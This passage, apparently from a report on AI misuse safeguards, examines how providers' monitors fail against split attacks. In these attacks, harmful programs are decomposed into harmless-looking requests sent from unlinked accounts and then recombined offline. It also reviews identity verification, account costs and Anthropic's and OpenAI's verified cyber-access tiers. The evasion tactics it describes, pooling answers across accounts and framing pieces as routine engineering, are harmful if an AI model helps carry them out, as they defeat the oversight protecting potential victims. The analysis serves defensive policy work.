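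All the tasks came from one field, and only 11 families of related tasks were new to the monitors. The protected service was a commercial DeepSeek model as it was on 30 July 2026. Another provider's model might refuse more of the pieces.

The researchers' least realistic assumption may be that the provider cannot link an attacker's accounts. Attacks in the unseen test set needed three or four requests on average, each from a new account. One careful person could probably keep that many accounts from being linked. A long intrusion may take thousands of requests, which leaves more room for mistakes. If each account had an independent 1% chance of exposing its owner, for example through a reused payment card, an attacker with four accounts would be exposed about 4% of the time. With a thousand accounts, exposure would be almost certain.

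Many known offenders aren't careful. The criminals in the Cisco Talos logs left their own prompt histories exposed online, and the operators of one large distillation campaign revealed it by sending the same fixed prompt from thousands of accounts. Monitors can catch people like these without solving the two-worlds problem. But we know about them because they were careless, so we can't use their cases to estimate how many careful attackers there are.

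### Evidence from outside the record

Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor that was given information about which answers each attacker had pooled. It stopped every attack and refused no harmless requests. No provider has that information, but several kinds of evidence can partly replace it.

If a provider can reliably verify identity, it can tell when accounts A, B and C belong to the same person and judge their three requests together. But three accomplices with genuine identities would still look like unrelated users.

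Making new accounts expensive limits retries, though it doesn't reveal who is pooling answers. Suppose a task has four pieces, the monitor blocks half of all attempts, and every attempt needs a new account. The attacker will need eight accounts on average. The attack costs $8 if each account costs $1, but $1,600 if each requires a stolen identity worth $200. The higher cost would discourage an individual with little money more than a government.

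Scoped authorisation limits what somebody can do with a capability. An agent with rules on its actions can refuse to touch a computer that isn't on an approved list, whatever its user has assembled elsewhere. These rules apply only while the agent is doing the work, so they don't stop a person from copying the code and running it themselves.

If the attacker joins the pieces and tests the program on the provider's own machines, the provider has a record of the finished program. A victim's report can also connect activity that looked unrelated, as Hugging Face's information did for OpenAI's agents in July. Such evidence may arrive only after the damage, but it adds information that another score computed from the prompts would not.

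### Verified access for security work

The programmes AI companies set up for security professionals in 2026 combine several of these measures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could prove more. It now calls the programme Daybreak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use it. Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* from one level to three in October.

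| Level | Who may apply | Main proof or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration details; a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team or firm, such as accreditation, certified testers or past reports |
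| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids; a detailed review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adult individuals and organisations | Individuals pass an identity check and use a physical security key; organisations pass a business check |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and company-controlled sign-in |

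Anthropic asks for more specific evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. A company's own red team must say who leads it and roughly how many people it has. It must also show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without accreditation can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

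Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's checks on individuals, which include government ID and a "know your customer" check like those banks use. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the identity company Persona verifies an organisation before OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. Persona also holds identity documents and selfies for Anthropic, adding to the personal data an outside company stores.

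The physical key makes a stolen password much less useful. It must hold a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, and OpenAI may withdraw an individual's access if the account no longer has a qualifying key. Anthropic requires that the keys programs use to log in be replaced frequently, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest level will no longer allow long-lived ones.

Both companies also restrict what members may do. OpenAI allows work only on systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and it bars members from passing their access on to customers. Anthropic bans activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks at every level. It normally requires members to let it retain data, but exempts some organisations.

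#### What verification changes

Verification can ease the trade-off between preventing misuse and serving harmless users when those users belong to stable, recognisable groups, such as security teams. A provider that verifies these teams can refuse more security requests from unverified users without cutting off most of the professionals who need the same help.

But these programmes control only requests that look like security work. Anthropic tells customers they don't need to join for everyday secure development, and its ordinary models will review code and fix known flaws for anyone. A split attack can use only requests that need no verification. Brown and colleagues' attacker described its pieces as routine engineering, and Sun and colleagues chose pieces that the service would answer for an unknown user. To stop those attacks through verification, a provider would also have to require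 identification for much ordinary programming help.

The companies also check people and organisations more closely than individual jobs. In-house red teams must confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This promise is better than the unsupported claims that worked for criminals in the Talos logs, because a known company makes it and can lose its access. But Anthropic still depends on the team to keep its word for each later test.

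Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It doesn't say how many people this affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone unqualified. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its identity and professional checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

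Some legitimate researchers still can't get full access. Individuals can't normally get the highest levels of access from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists other reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, while OpenAI's members include defence organisations and law-enforcement agencies.

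Approval doesn't guarantee help from the newest models either. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue's looser safeguards, but OpenAI later said in its guidance that Blue members get Astra only with the standard safeguards and need Red for the more permissive version. OpenAI says it is working to extend that version to Blue.

The two-worlds argument still applies inside a verified company. Three employees could each ask for one harmless-looking piece of the program and combine the pieces offline, and the provider's record would be the same as if they had never spoken. But the provider would know who they were. If an investigator later found the finished program on one of their computers, the provider could search all three employees' requests for the pieces, as long as it had kept those requests.
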